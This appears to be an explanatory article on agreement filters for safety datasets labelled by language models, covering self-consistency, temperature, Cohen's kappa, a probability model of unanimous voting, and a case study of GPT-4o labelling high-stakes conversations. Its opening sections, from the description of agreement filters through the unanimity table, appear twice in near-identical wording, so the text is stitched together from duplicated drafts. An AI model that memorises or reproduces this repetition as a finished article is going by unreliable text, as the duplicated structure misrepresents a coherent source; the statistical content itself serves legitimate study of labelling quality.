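# Filtering model-labelled safety datasets by whether the model agrees with itself

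## How an agreement filter works and which errors it cannot see

A safety evaluation dataset is a collection of test items, usually requests to a chatbot or replies from one, each with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers and outside researchers use these datasets to measure how often a language model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Traditionally, human annotators assign the labels, but this is slow and expensive, and reading thousands of descriptions of abuse is unpleasant, so many datasets now come largely from language models. One model writes the items, and the same model or a similar one, called the labelling model, assigns the labels.

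Labelling models make mistakes. A common remedy is an agreement filter, which collects several judgments of each item from the same model and keeps only the items on which the judgments agree. It depends on self-agreement, the share of one model's repeated judgments on an item that give the same label. Some filters compare the judgments of several models instead. Both kinds are cheap, need no human annotators, and remove some bad labels, but they cannot detect an error when the judgments agree on the wrong label.

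### One item through the pipeline

In an invented example, a developer wants to find out whether chatbots refuse too much, and asks a model for everyday requests that are harmless but that an overcautious chatbot might refuse. The model writes this request and labels it "safe": "Draft a friendly message to my ex-girlfriend's sister, as if from an old school friend, asking which gym my ex goes to now."

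The pipeline then sends the request back to the model *k* times, say five, each time in a fresh conversation with the same labelling instructions. If all five answers are "safe", self-agreement is 100% and the item goes into the dataset. If two of the five are "unsafe", a filter that requires unanimity drops the item.

Most people would probably call this request unsafe, because the user wants to track down a former partner under a false identity. The human reference label (the label used to check the model's, usually a majority vote of annotators) would then be "unsafe". But the request mentions no weapon, drug or threat, so a labelling model that relies on such cues will mislabel it in five runs out of five, and in fifty out of fifty. This is a stable error, a wrong label that the model repeats on nearly every run. It does harm later, when a tested model (one whose behaviour is measured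 with the finished dataset) sensibly declines the request and loses a point for excessive caution.

Pipelines differ in which answers must agree. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tried two filters on the same 5,000 model-written questions. The questions were for reasoning training and had no safety labels, but the steps are the same. Their self-consistency filter has the model answer each question repeatedly, adopts the most common answer, and rejects the question if that answer gets less than half the votes. It kept 4,034 questions. Their answer-consistency filter rejects a question unless the majority answer matches the one the model gave when it wrote the question, and it kept 2,926.

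Both filters raised a small model's average score on mathematics and science tests, from 53.0% when it was trained on the unfiltered questions to 55.1% with the self-consistency filter and 57.2% with the answer-consistency filter. Yu and colleagues attribute the stricter filter's advantage to the extra information a model has when it has just built a problem step by step, compared with a model given only the finished problem. A safety pipeline can apply the stricter filter by requiring later labels to match the label from the writing stage. This would not change the result for the gym request, because the model labelled it safe both times.

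A mental health example is closer to safety labelling. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o check messages to therapists for distorted patterns of thinking, such as treating one failure as proof of permanent failure. Each model labelled each message five times. The researchers kept a label only if it appeared in at least four runs, and discarded messages without such a label as ambiguous. The most consistent configuration left 2,369 of 2,530 messages.

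### Four signals that look alike

"The model was confident" can refer to at least four measurements, which detect different errors. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, gives an example that distinguishes most of them. The question is whether 3691 is prime, and the correct answer is yes.

Repeated sampling asks the same model the same question in the same words. In the example, the model answered "no" every time. The first two times, it explained that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and the third time, that it is divisible by 7 and 19. Both explanations are false, but a filter that compares only final labels cannot detect that the explanation changed.

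Agreement under rewording compares one model's answers to different wordings of a question. The same model answered correctly when asked whether 3691 "can only be divided by 1 and 3691". Rewording can therefore expose an error that depends on a particular phrasing. It is less likely to expose an error that comes from a general misconception. If a labelling model treats any politely worded request as harmless, it will give a polite paraphrase the same label.

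Checking agreement between models means asking different models the same question. A second model answered correctly when given the original wording. This comparison catches mistakes that only one model makes, so it catches fewer as the models' mistakes become more alike.

Unlike the other measures, stated confidence needs only one run. The user asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "95%" or "fairly certain". This answer is also generated text, so it need not match how often the model would repeat its label, let alone how often such labels are right. Zhang and colleagues collected these statements separately from their consistency scores.

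Most agreement filters use repeated sampling, which yields less information than the number of runs might suggest. When the label is a single word with no reasoning before it, the model has already computed a probability for each possible word, and repeated runs only estimate these probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends reading the probabilities directly where the provider makes them available. Five hundred runs would estimate them very precisely but add no information from outside the model.

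Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for truth. Because it isn't necessary, an agreement filter also discards some correct labels. In another of their examples, about a US senator, a model first gave the correct answer, then gave several incorrect ones when sampled with more randomness.

### Reliability, validity and chance agreement

Researchers who use questionnaires or human coders have long described this problem as the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is how well a measurement captures what its users want to measure.

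Klaus Krippendorff, a leading writer on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts by human readers), divides the evidence into three kinds. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he defines stability as one coder's ability to code the same documents the same way again. Replicability requires different coders, working independently from the same written instructions, to arrive at the same codes. Accuracy requires the codes to match a trusted standard. He ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest, so five runs of one labelling model supply the weakest kind. Adding a second model may not help much. Krippendorff also warns that coders chosen from among close acquaintances agree deceptively often, and two models with the same developer or overlapping training data are in a similar position.

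A labelling model can agree with itself every time (high reliability) and still give wrong labels (low validity). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies model judges, which are language models that grade or classify another model's output. It measures invariance, the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. Neither measure limits the other. A judge that returns the same verdict for everything has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, and it would pass every agreement filter. If half the items in a dataset are unsafe, a labelling model that always answers "unsafe" has a self-agreement of 100% and mislabels half the items.

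Actual judges do better than that, but there is still a gap between their invariance and their sensitivity. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on deciding whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, which is not a safety task. Human annotators decided which edits changed the meaning, so the result doesn't depend on another model's opinion. When the judges were set to an invariance of at least 0.90, their invariance was 0.945 and their sensitivity was 0.319. Chen and colleagues also infer from the independence of the two quantities that voting over repeated runs, which improves agreement, has no predictable effect on sensitivity.

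Sharma and colleagues argue for starting with reliability because, where experts disagree and no trusted standard exists, a labeller that contradicts itself from one run to the next gives nobody a stable label to check. That seems right, but consistent labels still have to be checked. When the researchers did this, three psychology experts reviewed 101 messages on which the models' consistent labels differed from the original human ones. The experts split almost evenly between the two sets of labels, and they agreed so little with each other that the review did not settle which set was better.

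Raw percentages of agreement can mislead even about reliability, because some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that two runs of a labelling model each mark 95 of 100 items "unsafe" and five "safe", but no item is marked "safe" by both. The runs agree on 90 items, all marked "unsafe". Two labellers who each picked "unsafe" at random 95% of the time would be expected to agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of items, so kappa is about −0.05. If both runs had split the items evenly between the labels, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

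The 95% figure comes from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of how well model judges agree with themselves. The study found the same effect in real data. Human judges who compared pairs of chatbot conversations scored 0.827 on plain accuracy against other humans, but 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two judges.

Kappa, however, corrects only for chance agreement, so it does not detect errors that the model makes consistently. If two runs both wrongly mark the gym request "safe", kappa still counts the match as agreement.

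### What unanimity keeps

A small probability model makes the trouble exact. Let *p* be the probability that the labelling model gives the correct label on a particular item in a single run. It varies from item to item. Assume that there are two possible labels and that, for a given item, the runs are independent draws. All *k* runs agree if all are right or all are wrong, so

probability of keeping the item = p^k + (1 − p)^k

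The expression stays the same when *p* and 1 − *p* are swapped, so an item that the model gets right 98% of the time is as likely to survive as one it gets wrong 98% of the time. With five runs, each has about a 90% chance of surviving, while an item with *p* at one half has a one in sixteen chance. The filter picks out items with *p* near one half, but it doesn't show whether *p* is above or below one half for the others.

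Now imagine a dataset with three kinds of item. On 80% of the items the model is nearly always right (*p* = 0.98), on 10% it might as well toss a coin (*p* = 0.5), and on 10% it is nearly always wrong (*p* = 0.02). A single run labels 83.6% of the whole dataset correctly. Five-run unanimity has this effect:

| Kind of item | Share of dataset | Chance of surviving | Retained, as share of original dataset | Retained with correct label |
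|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 80% | 90.4% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Coin toss | 10% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Nearly always wrong | 10% | 90.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| All items | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 72.6% |

About 88.6% of the retained items (72.6/82.0) are labelled correctly. That is five percentage points better than a single run, but the filter discards 18% of the items. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off.

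Further runs barely improve accuracy. Requiring unanimity across ten runs keeps 74% of the items at 88.9% accuracy, and requiring it across twenty keeps 60% at the same accuracy. A longer series removes "nearly always right" and "nearly always wrong" items at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 80 to 10 and accuracy can't rise above 80/(80 + 10), about 88.9%. A looser rule works much like a shorter series. Requiring four matching labels out of five, as Sharma and colleagues did, would keep 93% of these items at 87.3% accuracy.

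Filtering changes the mix of errors more than their number. The "nearly always wrong" items account for 60% of the wrong labels in a single run, and about 97% of those among the items retained after five runs. The filter has removed nearly every error that repeated labelling can reveal. If the developer reruns the labelling model as a check, the new label will match the old one on 97.6% of the retained items. The developer could easily mistake this agreement rate for the accuracy, which is nine percentage points lower.

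I chose no real dataset's proportions here, and the result depends heavily on them.

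## How an agreement filter works and which errors it cannot see

A safety evaluation dataset is a collection of test items, usually requests to a chatbot or replies from one, each with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers and outside researchers use these datasets to measure how often a language model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Human annotators have traditionally assigned the labels, but they are slow and expensive, and reading thousands of descriptions of abuse is unpleasant. Many datasets are therefore now produced largely by language models. One model writes the items, and the same model or a similar one, called the labelling model, assigns the labels.

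Labelling models make mistakes. A common remedy is an agreement filter, which has the model label each item several times and keeps only the items on which the labels agree. The filter depends on self-agreement, the share of repeated judgments by one model on one item that give the same label, though some filters compare the judgments of several models instead. The procedure is cheap, needs no human annotators, and removes some bad labels. However, it removes only items on which the model's labels vary, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

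### One item through the pipeline

In an invented example, a developer wants to find out whether chatbots refuse too much, and asks a model to write harmless everyday requests that an overcautious chatbot might decline. The model writes: "Draft a friendly message to my ex-girlfriend's sister, as if from an old school friend, asking which gym my ex goes to now." It labels this request "safe".

The pipeline then sends the request back to the model *k* times, say five, each time in a fresh conversation with the same labelling instructions. If all five answers are "safe", self-agreement is 100% and the item goes into the dataset. If two of the five are "unsafe", a filter that requires unanimity drops the item.

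Most people would probably call this request unsafe, because the user wants to track down a former partner under a false identity. The human reference label (the label used to check the model's, usually a majority vote of annotators) would then be "unsafe". But the request mentions no weapon, drug or threat, so a labelling model that relies on such cues will label it safe in every run, whether there are five runs or fifty. This is a stable error, a wrong label that the model repeats on nearly every run. It does harm later, when a tested model (one evaluated with the finished dataset) sensibly declines the request and loses a point for excessive caution.

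Agreement filters differ in which answers they compare. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tried two filters on the same 5,000 reasoning questions, which a model had written for training. The questions had no safety labels, but the filtering steps are the same. The self-consistency filter has the model answer each question repeatedly, adopts the most common answer, and rejects the question if that answer gets less than half the votes. It kept 4,034 questions. The answer-consistency filter rejects a question unless the later majority answer matches the one the model gave when it wrote the question. It kept 2,926.

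Both filters raised a small model's average score on mathematics and science tests, from 53.0% when it was trained on the unfiltered questions to 55.1% with the self-consistency filter and 57.2% with the stricter answer-consistency filter. Yu and colleagues attribute the stricter filter's advantage to the extra information a model has when it has just built a problem step by step, compared with when it sees only the finished problem. A safety pipeline can copy the idea by requiring the later labels to match the label from the writing stage. This would not change the result for the gym request, because the model labelled it "safe" both times.

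*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) describes a mental health task that is closer to safety labelling. The researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to detect distorted patterns of thinking, such as treating one failure as proof of permanent failure, in messages from people seeking a therapist's advice. Each model labelled each message five times. The researchers kept a label only if it appeared in at least four runs, and discarded messages without such a label as ambiguous. In the most consistent configuration, 2,369 of 2,530 messages remained.

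### Four signals that look alike

"The model was confident" can refer to at least four measurements, which detect different errors. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, has an example that distinguishes most of them. The question is whether 3691 is a prime number, which it is.

Repeated sampling asks the same model the same question in the same words. In the example, the model answered "no" every time. It twice gave the reason that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, then said that it is divisible by 7 and 19. A filter that compares only final labels would miss both the false reasons and the change between them.

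To test agreement under rewording, the filter asks the same model the question in different words. The same model answered correctly when the question became whether 1 and 3691 are the number's only factors. Rewording can therefore expose an error that depends on a particular phrasing. It is less useful for finding errors with a more general cause. For example, a labelling model that treats any polite request as harmless will give a polite paraphrase the same label.

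Checking agreement between models means giving the same question to different models. A second model answered the original wording correctly. This comparison catches mistakes that only one model makes, so it catches fewer as the models' mistakes become more alike.

Unlike the other measures, stated confidence needs only one run. The user asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "95%" or "fairly certain". This answer is also generated text, and it need not match how often the model would repeat its label, let alone how often such labels are right. Zhang and colleagues collected these statements separately from their consistency scores.

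Repeated sampling yields less information than the number of runs might suggest. When the label is a single word with no reasoning before it, the model computes a probability for each possible word, and repeated runs only estimate those probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends reading the probabilities directly where they are available. Five hundred runs would estimate the model's inclination very precisely but add no information from outside the model.

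Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for truth. Because it isn't necessary, an agreement filter discards some correct labels along with incorrect ones. In another of their examples, about a US senator, a model gave the correct answer first and then several incorrect ones when they sampled it with more randomness.

### Reliability, validity and chance agreement

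Researchers who use questionnaires or human coders have long described this problem with the terms reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is how well a measurement captures what its users want to measure.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks three kinds of evidence for the reliability of content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers. The weakest is stability, the ability of one coder to code the same documents the same way again. Next is replicability, which requires different coders, working independently from the same written instructions, to arrive at the same codes. The strongest is accuracy, which requires a match with a trusted standard. By that ranking, five runs of one labelling model supply the weakest kind of evidence. Adding a second model may not help much.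 Krippendorff also warns that coders chosen from among close acquaintances agree to a deceptive degree, and two models with the same developer or overlapping training data look a lot like such coders.

A model's labels can be perfectly reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. The paper studies model judges, which are language models that grade or classify another model's output. It measures invariance, the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. Neither quantity limits the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, and it would pass every agreement filter. For example, if half the items in a dataset are unsafe, a labelling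 model that always answers "unsafe" has a self-agreement of 100% and mislabels half the items.

Actual judges do better than that, but there is still a gap between their invariance and their sensitivity. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, which is not a safety task. Human annotators decided which edits changed the meaning, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment. When the judges were set to an invariance of at least 0.90, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319. Chen and colleagues also infer that voting over repeated runs, which improves agreement, has no predictable effect on sensitivity, because the two quantities are independent.

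Sharma and colleagues argue for starting with reliability where experts disagree and no trusted standard exists, because nobody can check a labeller that contradicts itself from one run to the next. That seems right, but consistent labels still need checking. Sharma and colleagues had three psychology experts review 101 messages on which the model's consistent labels differed from the original human ones. The experts split almost evenly between the two sets of labels, and they agreed so little with each other that the review was inconclusive.

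Raw percentages of agreement can mislead even about reliability, because some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two runs of a labelling model each mark 95 of 100 items "unsafe" and five "safe", with no overlap between their "safe" items. They agree on 90 items, all marked "unsafe". Two labellers who picked "unsafe" at random 95% of the time would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of items on average, so kappa is about −0.05. If both runs had split the items evenly between the labels, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

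The 95% figure comes from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of how well model judges agree with themselves. The study found a similar gap in real data. Human judges who compared pairs of chatbot conversations scored 0.827 on plain accuracy against other humans, but 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that can handle more than two judges.

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for errors the model makes consistently. If two runs both mark the gym request "safe" because of the same systematic error, kappa still counts them as agreeing.

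### What unanimity keeps

A small probability model makes the trouble exact. Let *p* be the probability that the labelling model gives the correct label on a particular item in a single run. It varies from item to item. Assume that there are two possible labels and that, for a given item, the runs are independent draws. All *k* runs agree if all are right or all are wrong, so

probability of keeping the item = p^k + (1 − p)^k

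Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the expression unchanged, so an item that the model gets right 98% of the time is as likely to survive as one it gets wrong 98% of the time. With five runs, each has about a 90% chance of surviving, while an item with *p* at one half has a one-in-sixteen chance. The filter identifies items with *p* near one half, but it does not show whether the model is usually right or wrong on the others.

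Now imagine a dataset with three kinds of item. On 80% of the items the model is nearly always right (*p* = 0.98), on 10% it might as well toss a coin (*p* = 0.5), and on 10% it is nearly always wrong (*p* = 0.02). A single run labels 83.6% of the whole dataset correctly. Five-run unanimity has this effect:

| Kind of item | Share of dataset | Chance of surviving | Retained, as share of original dataset | Retained with correct label |
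|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 80% | 90.4% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Coin toss | 10% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Nearly always wrong | 10% | 90.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| All items | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 72.6% |

About 88.6% of the retained items (72.6/82.0) are correct, five percentage points more than with a single run. The filter discards 18% of the items to achieve this, which a developer might reasonably accept.

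Further runs barely improve accuracy. Ten-run unanimity keeps 74% of the items at 88.9% accuracy, and twenty-run unanimity keeps 60% at the same accuracy. Longer series remove the "nearly always right" and "nearly always wrong" items at the same rate, so the ratio between them remains 80 to 10 and accuracy can't rise past 80/(80 + 10), about 88.9%. A looser rule works much like a shorter series. Requiring four matching labels out of five, as Sharma and colleagues did, would keep 93% of these items at 87.3% accuracy.

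The filter changes the mix of errors more than their number. The "nearly always wrong" items account for 60% of the wrong labels in a single run, but about 97% of the wrong labels among items retained after five runs. The filter has removed nearly every error that repetition could reveal. If the developer reruns the labelling model to check the retained items, the new label will match the old one on 97.6% of them. The developer could easily mistake that figure for the accuracy, which is nine points lower.

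The proportions are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the model were nearly always wrong on 1% of the items and nearly always right on 89%, the ceiling would be close to 99%. If the 80% and the 10% were swapped, so that the model was nearly always wrong on most of the dataset, the pattern of agreement would be the same as before, but only 11% of the retained labels would be correct. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone and has to compare the labels with something outside the model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for factual questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as stable when 15 samples all repeated the same wrong answer. On those errors, a detector based on agreement did about as well as guessing, or worse.

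The calculation also assumes that every item has a correct label, but some may not. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues that some disagreements between coders reflect real ambiguity in the text.

### Why a lower temperature raises agreement

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by a weighted random draw. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software in theory always takes the most likely token, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). At any temperature *T* above zero, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one.

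If a model leans 60 to 40 towards "safe" on an item, five runs at temperature 1 are unanimous about 9% of the time. This rises to 16% at temperature 0.5, 54% at 0.2 and 100% at zero. Lowering the temperature hides the model's uncertainty without adding any information about the item. In the three-part dataset above, the model would agree with itself on every item at temperature zero, so the filter would remove nothing. Accuracy would be about 85% if half the coin-toss items were labelled correctly, which is worse than the 88.6% that the same filter reaches with ordinary sampling.

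Miller gives the general form of this argument under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" Lowering the temperature may turn randomness within each item, which repeated sampling can average out, into fixed differences between items, which remain however often each item is sampled. In a worked example with one-token true-or-false answers, the minimum variance of the scores is 1/12 when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it triples to 1/4 when a lower temperature moves each probability to 0 or 1.

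Using GPT-4o, Sharma and colleagues' procedure discarded 642 of the 2,530 messages as ambiguous at temperature 0.7, but only 407 at 0.5. The messages and the model were the same, so for more than 200 messages the label "ambiguous" reflected the sampling settings at least as much as the text.

Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off for three model judges that had to decide whether summaries matched their source articles. Each judge then agreed with itself perfectly, but accuracy against human labels did not improve for any of them. Qwen 3, the best of the three, scored 79.2% with sampling off, compared with an average of 79.4% for single runs with sampling on and 80.6% for a majority vote over three such runs. They describe the 0.2-point drop from the single-run average as a loss in performance, though it is small enough to be noise. The majority vote's advantage is more convincing, and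 it exists only because the runs differ.

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how servers group requests into batches, and all 1,000 were identical with software that corrects for this. Some self-agreement scores therefore partly reflect how busy a server was. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found differences at temperature zero when models repeated a data analysis ten times.

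Temperature may matter less for recent models that reason at length before they answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) compared repeated runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro in its thinking mode and found a kappa of roughly 0.77 to 0.80 at every temperature from 0 to 1, while accuracy rose slightly with temperature. Lowering the temperature did not make the runs agree more, probably because a long chain of reasoning gives small differences many chances to grow before the label appears.

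### From repeat coding to self-consistency voting

Repetition began as a modest check on human coders. If a coder codes the same documents differently the second time, either the coder was careless or the instructions were unclear. Coding them the same way passes only a minimum test, so the analyst still needs other coders; Krippendorff calls replicability, which is agreement between different coders, "the reliability measure of choice". A language model can repeat the task at very little cost, and in a fresh conversation it has no memory of its earlier answer.

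Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made repetition popular with language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model work through each problem up to 40 times with some randomness, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Variety among the attempts helped, and the vote worked less well when they generated the attempts with beam search, which produces more similar outputs.

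Wang and colleagues also found that the share of attempts giving the most common answer correlated with accuracy. They suggested using low consistency as a sign of low confidence. An agreement filter makes the stronger assumption that high consistency means a label is trustworthy.

Agreement between runs is especially weak evidence that a safety label is correct. Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because faulty reasoning is less likely than correct reasoning to keep reaching the same answer. In arithmetic, errors can spread over many wrong numbers. Suppose that a model is wrong 98% of the time on some problem, and that its errors spread evenly over ten wrong answers. The chance that five runs all give the same wrong answer is then about one in 11,000. If the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", every error gives the same wrong answer, and the chance is 90%. Errors can also repeat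 when many answers are possible. The stable errors that Tan and colleagues collected came from open trivia and science questions, where the models could have given almost any wrong answer but gave the same one every time.

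## A safety dataset written, labelled and filtered by GPT-4o

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted low-compute detectors to flag "high-stakes" chatbot conversations, where the text suggests that the interaction might lead to significant harm. They needed thousands of labelled conversations to train the detectors and thousands more to test them. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training set and labelled both sets.

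### Writing and scoring the items

GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, from a given subject, type of user and kind of impact. Given the environment as the subject, teachers and students as the users, and permanent harm as the impact, it described a class that finds dead fish near a polluting chemical plant and another class whose composting project is losing volunteers. It then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the messages in a pair as similar as the situations allowed. Here, a coastal resident pleads for ways to gather evidence against the plant before the damage becomes irreversible, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in compost. The finished dataset held about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi, in several tones, lengths and styles.

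Next, GPT-4o judged each message. McKenzie and colleagues prompted it to give a short explanation, then a score for the stakes, then a score for its confidence in its answer, both from 1 to 10. They labelled messages with stakes scores of 1 to 3 "low-stakes" and those with scores of 8 to 10 "high-stakes". To make the labels unambiguous, they discarded messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or low confidence. One discarded message, written as high-stakes, is an argument that admitting an error protects integrity, and it is hard to tell what is at risk.

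They also removed messages containing words that revealed the label. A classifier based only on which words appeared in a message correctly labelled 88.9% of the training data, relying on words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low stakes.

For the test sets, McKenzie and colleagues took existing text from six collections: harmful requests to a chatbot, conversations in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o scored these items with the same prompt, and the same kind of filter removed the doubtful ones. The researchers then balanced each set so that half its items were high-stakes. The final sets range from 86 to 2,984 items.

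The paper is inconsistent about the confidence cut-off. The main text gives 8 for the training data and says the test sets went through the same process. An appendix on the test sets gives 6, but the next appendix, on labelling, gives 8 again. With a cut-off of 6, items on which GPT-4o rated its confidence at 6 or 7 would have stayed in the test sets.

The stakes rule removes items that GPT-4o confidently rates as middling, as well as doubtful ones. A conversation about a moderately risky purchase might get a stakes score of 6 with a confidence of 10, and the filter would still discard it. The detectors are therefore tested without intermediate cases, which a deployed detector would have to classify as high or low stakes.

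### What one statement of confidence can replace

The filter uses the confidence that GPT-4o states after writing an explanation and a score. GPT-4o judged each item once, so this is not strictly an agreement filter. Nobody measured how often GPT-4o would have given the same label again.

This matters most for items that the model labels inconsistently. Requiring five runs to agree would discard nearly all items that the model is equally likely to label either way, but the one-pass filter keeps any that happen to get an extreme score and high confidence in the single run. Many inconsistently labelled items probably get middling scores and are dropped anyway, but finding out how many would require repeated runs.

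GPT-4o may waver on text like this. When Sharma and colleagues had it label messages to therapists five times, its agreement across runs was only 0.52 to 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Their task had many more than two possible labels, so GPT-4o would presumably be more consistent when choosing only between high and low stakes.

A model's stated confidence seems to provide much the same information as repeated runs, and to miss the same errors. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task with three runs of each. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same version, 0.76 between versions, and 0.54 against the majority label of human annotators. The models' stated confidence tracked agreement with their own repeated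 output more closely than agreement with people. A confidence filter can therefore roughly replace a few extra runs, but it is a poor substitute for rewording the task and a worse one for asking people.

Asking for confidence also changed the labels. It raised the share of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share marked as hate speech by one point. Showing the models the same tweets six at a time instead of one at a time lowered their mean confidence on offensive language by 6.6 points. A fixed confidence cut-off such as 8 out of 10 would keep different items depending on how the prompt was laid out.

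*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether real repetition would have served McKenzie and colleagues better. Seven open models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times, and a text counted as unstable if its label changed at least once. For some models, unstable labels identified the texts that human annotators disagreed on. How well this worked depended heavily on the model, and the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models changed their labels much less often than Llama 3.1-8B did. If a model rarely changes its labels, ten runs may flag few of the items that people dispute.

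### The human check

To check GPT-4o's labels, the main contributors to McKenzie and colleagues' paper scored items from each test set for stakes from 1 to 10. Two people scored each item, and they converted the scores to "high" or "low" using a threshold of 5. Averaged over the six sets, an annotator agreed with GPT-4o's label 86.7% of the time and with the other annotator 77.6% of the time.

The paper reports a sample of 20 items per test set, but its percentages imply a larger one. On ToolACE, the tool-use set, annotators agreed with each other on 79.49% of items, which fits 31 out of 39 but is impossible with 20 items. Each person probably scored 20 items. Four people scoring 20 each, with two people per item, would cover 40 items.

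That GPT-4o agrees with people better than they agree with each other sounds like a remarkable result. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a forum summary of the project, give the two percentages together as validation of the labels. But a gap of this size follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each annotator departs from GPT-4o's label on 13.3% of items, independently of the other annotator. With only two labels available, the annotators agree when both match GPT-4o or both depart from it:

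0.867² + 0.133² ≈ 0.77

The same calculation comes close to the observed agreement in each of the six sets:

| Test set | Annotator with GPT-4o | Annotator with annotator | Expected between annotators if departures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (harmful requests) | 88.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 93.2% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| MTS Dialog (doctors and patients) | 83.8% | 78.4% | 72.8% |
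| ToolACE (tool use) | 87.2% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Aya Redteaming | 75.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Mental Health | 92.3% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Average | 86.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |

The samples are small, with margins of error of 12 to 21 points on the agreement between annotators, so the fit is this close partly by luck.

The pattern is, however, decent evidence that GPT-4o's labels in the finished test sets do not contain many stable errors that are obvious to people. If they did, both annotators would have rejected the same labels, and they would have agreed with each other more often than independence predicts. Assuming the two averages cover the same items, both annotators rejected GPT-4o's label on only about 2% of items, and exactly one rejected it on about 22%.

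It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o judges stakes better than a person does. The filter removed every item to which GPT-4o gave a middling score, so GPT-4o in effect skipped the items it found hard, which the annotators could not do. If one annotator gave an item a 4 and the other a 7, the threshold turned a mild difference into a disagreement, whereas GPT-4o's labels all came from scores near the ends of the scale. The annotators had also defined the concept and built the dataset. Readers from outside the team might well draw the line elsewhere, and if both annotators misread an item in the same way as GPT-4o, their labels would confirm its mistake.

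On Aya Redteaming, the check gives little support to the labels. Annotators matched GPT-4o on 75% of items and each other on 58%. The set is split evenly between the two labels, so an annotator who guessed would match GPT-4o half the time, and 75% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.5. For the two annotators, kappa would be about 0.17 if they also used the two labels equally often. The filter had passed these items as unambiguous, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that many of the prompts depend on cultural background knowledge. One is a request for a funny story about sati, the former practice in India of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre.

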